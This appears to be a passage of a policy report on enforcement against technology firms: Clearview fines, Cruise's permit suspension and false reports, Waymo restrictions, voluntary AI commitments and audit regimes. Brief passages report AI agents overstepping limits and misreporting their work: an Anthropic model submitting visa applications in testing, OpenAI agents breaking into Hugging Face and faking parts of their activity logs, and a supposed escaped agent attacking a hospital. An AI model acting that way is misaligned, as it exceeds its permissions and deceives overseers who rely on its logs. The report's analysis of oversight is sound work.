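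The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, even if the data are already public. It has stricter rules for biometric data, which identify people by their bodies. The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had no legal basis for its police service, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of European data-protection authorities. The regulator compared Clearview's numerical codes to fingerprints and said collecting and using them was prohibited.

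The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Britain kept a nearly identical law after leaving the EU.

### Five fines

| Country | Decision | Fine | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | Reportedly not paid or obeyed |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Stop collecting and delete | Under appeal |
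| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | Reportedly not paid or obeyed |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply | Stop collecting and delete | Reportedly not paid or obeyed |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Reportedly not paid or obeyed |

The EU fines total €95.7 million. The reports that Clearview has not paid them come from coverage of a criminal complaint against the company in October 2025. CyberInsider wrote that outside Britain the company had neither paid nor stopped using Europeans' data.

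A regulator can normally collect an unpaid fine from a company's bank account or property. Clearview has no office or known assets in the EU, and its customers are American government agencies and their contractors, so there are no European payments to intercept. A European regulator would need an American court's help to reach its money in New York, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines.

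Larger fines do not help if the company will never pay them. France fined Clearview another €5.2 million when it missed its deadline, apparently with no effect.

Clearview called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and … unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor, and argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The regulator could still act against customers, and it warned Dutch organisations that they would face penalties if they used the tool. Such warnings can keep Clearview out of the European market, but they do not remove Europeans' data from its database.

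### The British case

Clearview did contest its British fine. In 2023 a tribunal agreed that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. The ICO appealed. Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, reversed most of that ruling and held that the law covered Clearview. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, as the law firm RPC explains in *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026).

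Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute from the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, in which case it loses. If it only supplies a search tool, they must decide whether its work is still closely enough related to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it. Privacy International argues that only governments can claim such an exemption. A ruling for Clearview on that point could also help AI developers that sell to foreign armies and police forces.

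No judgment had been reported by early December 2026, more than four years after the fine. If the ICO wins, it must still defend the fine itself and then collect it. Yet Clearview seems to see the British case as a threat. It argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). One likely difficulty is that a photograph rarely shows where its subject lives, so Clearview might have to delete far more than British residents' pictures to be sure it complied.

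### Pursuing the directors

When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the regulator would investigate whether it could also fine Clearview's managers. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* quotes him as saying that directors are liable if they know about a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. After several public fines, Clearview's directors could hardly claim they didn't know about the violations.

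In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI and its managers. Some data-protection violations are crimes under Austrian law, and executives could go to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The headline of PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* overstates this step, because a complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and they decide whether to bring charges. Even a conviction might not put an American executive in prison, since extradition would be uncertain, but it could make travel to Europe risky for that executive, which an uncollected fine against the company does not do.

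### What Illinois achieved

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, seeking $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, sued Clearview under the Illinois act in 2020. A May 2022 settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies access to its database unless it complies with the act. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results. It had sold to private companies that wanted to identify people on surveillance footage, but Hamilton writes that it has served only government agencies and their contractors since the settlement, if not earlier. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete its whole database or stop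 selling to police across the country.

This worked partly because individuals could sue, and partly because Clearview has its headquarters in New York and could not ignore an American court as it ignored European regulators. European victims might do better by suing in European courts than their regulators have done with fines, because American courts are more willing to enforce foreign awards of compensation than foreign fines. The victims would first have to persuade an American judge that the European court had jurisdiction over Clearview.

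### Compensation that depends on the company's success

Other people sued Clearview for damages, and a court combined eleven of their cases in Illinois. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, an example of the judgment-proof problem. The class's lawyers later cited an estimate that the company was worth about $225 million in January 2024. Damages of $1,000 each for 225,000 people would have used up that entire sum, and Illinois has more than 12 million residents.

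The two sides then agreed that the claimants would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if it sold shares to the public, merged or was sold. The stake was worth $51.75 million on the 2024 estimate. A court-appointed settlement master, a retired judge, could instead sell the claim to an investor or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The revenue payment might be far less than the stake's estimated value. If Clearview's revenue were a hypothetical $20 million a year, 17 percent of two and a half years' revenue would be $8.5 million.

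Two class members objected that the settlement tied their compensation to the "continuation and expansion" of the conduct they had sued to stop. Class members might receive more if Clearview collected more faces and sold more searches. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal, partly because it placed no new limits on Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. If Vermont's separate lawsuit succeeds in banning Clearview from the state, it will protect residents' privacy but may also reduce the value of the class's stake.

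Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. The main argument for it was that the claimants might otherwise get nothing. The mediator, another retired judge, had seen Clearview's finances and testified that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. A trial might have bankrupted Clearview and left the claimants competing with its other creditors. The claimants could have asked for limits on Clearview instead of money, but the company was unlikely to agree to give up its business model.

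In July 2026 the appeals court accepted this reasoning but overturned the settlement's approval on other grounds. The settlement gave each Illinois claimant ten shares of the fund, claimants in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. All eight original class representatives had also refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them. The case returned to the lower court, which will need evidence of what the revenue option is worth if the parties propose a similar deal.

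The appeals court gave the moral objection little weight in this case because the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, but it did not dismiss the objection in general. The argument would be stronger against a company whose main product was plainly illegal, since payments to its victims would depend on further lawbreaking.

### Deleting data and models

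A deletion order can work even against a company with little cash. The AI example usually cited first is the FTC's 2021 order requiring Everalbum, a photo app company, to destroy its models. The agency alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition without proper consent and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts.

The order covered the models because training on a photograph slightly changes a model's weights, and deleting the photograph does not reverse those changes. The surest remedy is to delete the model and train another without the data. Researchers are developing ways to make a finished model "unlearn" particular examples with less computation, but it is hard to prove that those examples no longer affect the model.

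Deletion is also hard to verify. An inspector can see that a file is gone from one server, but a copy may survive in a backup or with a contractor. A person who searches for herself in Clearview and finds nothing cannot tell whether the company deleted her data or only hid her from the results. The company may also have used a forbidden model to train a newer one, which would keep some of the benefit after the original was deleted.

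Records of which data trained which model would help regulators check compliance, especially if the company had to start keeping them before any dispute. Once people have downloaded a model, even an honest developer cannot delete their copies.

### Fining a large developer from abroad

Large AI developers are easier to fine than Clearview because they have offices, bank accounts and paying customers in many countries. They can also pay in cash. Hamilton lists Illinois biometric settlements of $650 million with Facebook, $100 million with Google, $92 million with TikTok and $35 million with Snap. Apple faces a similar case worth up to $32.5 billion (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*).

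In September 2026 Ireland fined Google €403 million over its use of location data and gave it six months to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). Google can appeal, and Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, so payment could take years. But Google has too much business in Europe to ignore the decision.

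However, a company can leave a country, which limits how much a foreign regulator can make it pay. Suppose a developer has $300 million of assets in a country and expects to earn another $2 billion there. It would rather pay a $1 billion fine than leave. If the fine were $3 billion, it would lose less by abandoning the assets and the market, unless other countries helped collect the money. The AI Act's fines are a percentage of worldwide turnover, so they could exceed this limit for a company that does little of its business in Europe.

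If the company left the country, its sales there would end, but the harm might not. Clearview can search for Europeans without any European customers, and an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a hospital in Greece. If the developer had no assets in Greece, the Greek authorities would depend on the American government to stop it.

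## Driverless cars and the power to withdraw a permit

European regulators could fine Clearview, but they could not stop its searches. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can stop a driverless taxi company in a day, because the company needs a DMV permit to use public roads. In October 2023 the DMV stopped Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, and Cruise never regained the right to operate in the state without a human driver.

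### How California licenses driverless cars

The DMV is responsible for vehicle safety and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for passenger safety, as CPUC (2024) explains. A company needs one DMV permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third, the deployment permit, to offer a commercial service. It also needs the CPUC's permission to carry passengers.

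California's DMV tightened its rules in April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must now drive 50,000 test miles at each phase (500,000 for heavy trucks) and present a structured case that its vehicles are safe. It must also report collisions, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic. Since July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send the company a notice, which it must answer within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

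If the DMV finds an unreasonable risk to the public, it can suspend a permit immediately. The company can demand a hearing, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. The company also has to show that it has fixed the problem.

Until 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a whole permit, which made it reluctant to act. In August 2023, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new rules let the department restrict how many cars a company runs and where, when and in what weather they drive.

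### What Cruise told officials

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured, and Cruise paid her $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

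By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. They planned to show regulators a video without explaining it, and they did not mention the dragging.

| Agency | What it learned on 3 October | When it got the full account | Sanction |
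|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | Saw a video that, it says, ended when the car first stopped | Full video on 13 October | Suspended both driverless permits |
| CPUC | Got a phone call that left out the dragging | Full video on 19 October | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | Got the full video, but a written report that left out the dragging | Corrected report on 3 November | $1.5 million |

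The DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw. The firm thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and it found no proof that employees meant to deceive anyone. However, the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators.

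In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report to influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission does not strictly conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent, which mainly concerned the meetings rather than the written report. Still, it makes it harder to believe that a bad connection was the main problem.

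### The suspension and the fines

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, three weeks after the collision, mainly because it said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it automatically lost its authority to offer driverless rides, as the CPUC noted in a *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees.

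Cruise was not fined until June 2024, when the CPUC accepted a settlement of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company had withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) described this as the maximum, but the CPUC's earlier ruling had also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence, or $1.5 million over 15 days. In September, under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and report every 90 days on its software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks.

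The federal prosecutors charged Cruise but agreed not to take it to trial if it kept to certain terms, an arrangement called a deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise paid $500,000 and promised to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years.

The three fines total about $2.1 million. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and expected this to cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year. The fines equalled less than 19 hours of the spending GM expected to cut.

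The cost of the suspension itself is harder to estimate. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), but that covers the whole venture. GM attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition, and did not mention the suspension. Even if the suspension wasted only a tenth of one year's $1 billion in spending, it cost GM $100 million, nearly 50 times the fines. A company deciding what to tell the DMV therefore has much more reason to fear losing its permit than being fined.

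### Why Arizona prosecuted Uber's driver

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving. The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

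Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The county attorney who reviewed Uber's role had decided in 2019 there was no basis for charging the company, but did not publish detailed reasons.

A likely explanation is that, in Arizona, a company generally commits a serious crime only if its directors or senior managers took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. Vasquez's mistake was a single act that a camera in the car had recorded. Uber's failings were spread across decisions by many engineers and managers, and a prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone senior was criminally at fault. Cruise was easier to charge because its offence was filing a false report, which prosecutors could prove without showing that anyone had criminally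 caused the injury.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Neither he nor California's DMV had to identify a guilty individual first, because they were deciding whether a company's cars should be on the road. This also means a suspension may not settle who was to blame.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its new power to impose partial restrictions, barring Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from driving on California freeways without a human in the car. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and no car crashed.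 It also said it would keep testing on freeways with a specialist aboard (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because a software fault could send them into closed freeway construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The DMV had also imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Despite both measures, the cars entered a construction zone again. A recall requires a company to fix a known defect, but the DMV's order keeps the cars off freeways until Waymo shows that its fix works. Waymo had another recall in May, over flooded roads, and Carscoops reported two more in November, one of which had no fix yet.

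Waymo's overall safety record is good. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's own finding that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares the total with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

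The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, although they did worse than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, according to the IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

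These averages don't show whether Waymo's cars are safe around construction workers. The November incidents injured nobody, so they don't count as injury crashes. But the averages are a good reason not to ban the whole fleet. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over the same distance in which Waymo has 18. If Waymo shut down and its passengers made the same trips in ordinary cars, there would be 82 more injury crashes. If freeways accounted for a tenth of that benefit, a freeway ban would cause only about eight more. Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune, though it also chose to pause freeway rides in other states.

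### Could a permit work for an AI model?

Four conditions helped California enforce its permits. They hold less well for AI models that people use online, and least well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Condition | Driverless taxi | Model offered online | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | A crash leaves a victim and often witnesses | Harm may be hidden in private conversations | Even the developer may not see how people use it |
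| Known operator | The company named on the permit | Developer known, but many other businesses may build on the model | Anyone with a copy |
| Local territory | Police can impound a car | Servers and users may be in different countries | Copies can run anywhere |
| Mandatory reports | Crashes and system failures | Only some incidents, under laws such as SB 53 | Few users have any duty to report |

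A regulator with power over the developer can still control an online model, sometimes more easily than a fleet of cars. The developer could switch off one feature, such as web browsing, for every user within minutes and leave the rest running. This would resemble Waymo's freeway restriction. If the developer is abroad and refuses to comply, the regulator can try to block access locally, but some users will get around the block.

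Withdrawing a permit for an open-weight model would not remove the copies people already have. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether to approve the model before its release, as Senator Schiff's bill would require for advanced models. California's approach to Waymo on freeways, allowing it first and reconsidering later, would not work for these models.

Reporting was unreliable even for cars. Cruise left the most important fact out of its reports, and the DMV found out because another agency knew. If the only record of an AI model's behaviour is on the developer's servers, a regulator may have no other agency to ask.

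### Do permits cost lives?

If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, every delay in deploying them causes injuries and deaths. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) cites Waymo's estimate that its cars have avoided 707 injury crashes, and suggests deploying them everywhere. More than 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If driverless cars replaced 1 percent of human driving and cut deaths by the 82 percent Waymo reports for injury crashes, they would save about 330 lives a year. It is uncertain whether they would reduce deaths by that much, because deaths are much rarer than injuries and so harder to measure.

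One reply is that Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies' cars. A permit lets the DMV stop Cruise while Waymo continues, and the required tests and reports help it judge how safe each company's cars are. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds that being safer than humans is too low a standard, because human drivers are so dangerous. This is a reason to demand further improvement, but not to keep a safer car off the road.

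The 50,000-mile testing requirement is modest for a large company. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 61,000 a day, so its fleet could meet the requirement in less than a day. A start-up with ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 50 days. Delay is a bigger concern after a suspension, because the DMV sets no time limit. A company that has fixed its cars may have to wait for officials to agree, while its former passengers travel with human drivers.

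## Voluntary commitments and outside audits

No US law requires a permit to release an AI model. The federal government has relied largely on promises from AI companies and, more recently, on auditors those companies hire.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to the Biden White House. These included having outsiders help test their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises were to last until binding rules covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

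Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect employees who might steal a model. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

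The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit 17.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this promise, though some of the sixteen mostly used other companies' models and had few weights to protect.

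A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Other scores were too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Without those points, the average would fall to about 50 percent. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step towards a vague promise such as "advancing privacy", even if the company's other actions undermined it.

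The scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government's AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

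### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding promise on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The company argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, and that a single company could not build some of the security needed against the most capable attackers.

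In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to report regularly on its models' risks, publish a list of safety goals, and at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It said it would still delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. By September the commentator Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, so the first condition may already hold, but the company's leaders decide whether the risk is significant.

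Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but warned that the loss of fixed thresholds could let the danger rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause requires little sacrifice while models are weak, so a company that withdraws it once models become dangerous has given the public very little. Anthropic's best answer is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

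Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. In November he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Since February, whether Anthropic holds back a model has depended more on the company's own willingness.

A company can also stop without having promised to. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. But when a company sets no threshold in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped too late or failed to stop on other occasions when it should have.

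### When a promise becomes enforceable

Breaking a public promise is usually legal, but misleading people about it may be illegal. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

Suppose a developer states on its website that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without such a test. The statement is false, and a parent choosing a chatbot for a child might have relied on it. The FTC would have a much harder case if the developer had stated only that it "aims to work with outside experts", because the agency might have to show that the developer had no such aim when it published the sentence.

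Anthropic announced its change, so it would be hard to argue that it deceived anyone about the models it trained afterwards. A company takes a bigger legal risk if it leaves an old promise on its website and quietly ignores it. This risk gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises, which are also the least useful to the public.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but some states can seek penalties, as New Mexico did from Meta. Investors can sue over false statements that affected the price of their shares, and these lawsuits will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public. A customer can write a safety promise into a contract.

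Legislators can also give a company's own policy legal force, as California did with the safety frameworks in SB 53. But a developer may still weaken its framework under that law, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### New York City's law on hiring software

A law can also require outsiders to check a company's AI. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 5 July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

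The auditor must be independent and must calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination lawsuit.

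The city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also raised problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups the tests cover. They work for a firm that sells auditing software, so they have both experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

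A more basic problem is that few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city interprets this phrase narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor or be able to override a person's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets this definition, and need not tell anyone what it decided. An employer without a published audit may have no such software, may have software it considers exempt, or may be violating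 the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure. But an employer with a bad result could also have decided that its tool was exempt and kept the audit private. Or it could have stopped using the tool, in which case the law would have worked without leaving a public record.

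In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, especially when the employer has left out the required notice. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the right department. The department had found one violation among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

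The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe almost $550,000. But few employers will worry about a fine from a department that misses most violations. The city could make violations easier to find by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and, if it considers the software exempt, why. Inspectors could check the declarations, and the city could treat a false one as a violation in itself.

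### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the 2023 commitments, but SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, had not. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

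Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the one-page accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). It contained no penalties or deadlines. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee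 review their compliance by that date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The task force had already begun asking for information. A State Department spokesman said the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

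The accord has some advantages over a law. It should put auditors in place within about three months, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. It also covers several rivals at once, which partly answers Anthropic's objection to acting alone. Its text allows for turning these steps into law later, when legislators could see which had worked. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

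His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet policy research centre, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Wheeler (2026) objects, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

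### Six questions about an audit

Whether an audit protects anyone depends on its terms. The table uses six questions to compare the New York City law with what the White House and the companies have published about the accord.

| Question | New York City's hiring law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses and pays the auditor?** | The employer or the software's supplier | The AI company |
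| **What may the auditor see?** | Largely left to the auditor to arrange | Not specified |
| **What is the standard?** | A formula for bias, with no pass mark | Each company's internal standards |
| **Who reads the result?** | The public can read a summary | A committee of the company's board |
| **What follows a failure?** | Fines for having no audit; none for a biased result | No penalty |
| **Who audits the auditor?** | No dedicated body, though auditors must be independent | Nobody named |

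An auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason to be lenient, as with Facebook's privacy assessors. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Others were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that a second team would recheck some of their readings.

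Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than an expert's judgement of an AI model. Still, the six companies could copy most of the experimental system by paying into a common fund and letting the task force assign the auditors and have some of their work repeated.

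An auditor of a frontier developer needs records of internal tests as well as access to released models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so an auditor who examined only released models could not have prevented it. The auditor would also need to collect some of the records independently, because METR found that those agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic has separately promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but the accord's published terms do not require this of the other five.

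The standard is a problem partly because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. And if each company writes its own standards, their audit results will not be comparable. Suppose one company promises to monitor every internal test and manages 95 percent, while another promises to monitor half and does so. The first fails its audit and the second passes, although the first is much more careful. Accountants avoid this by checking every public company against shared accounting rules.

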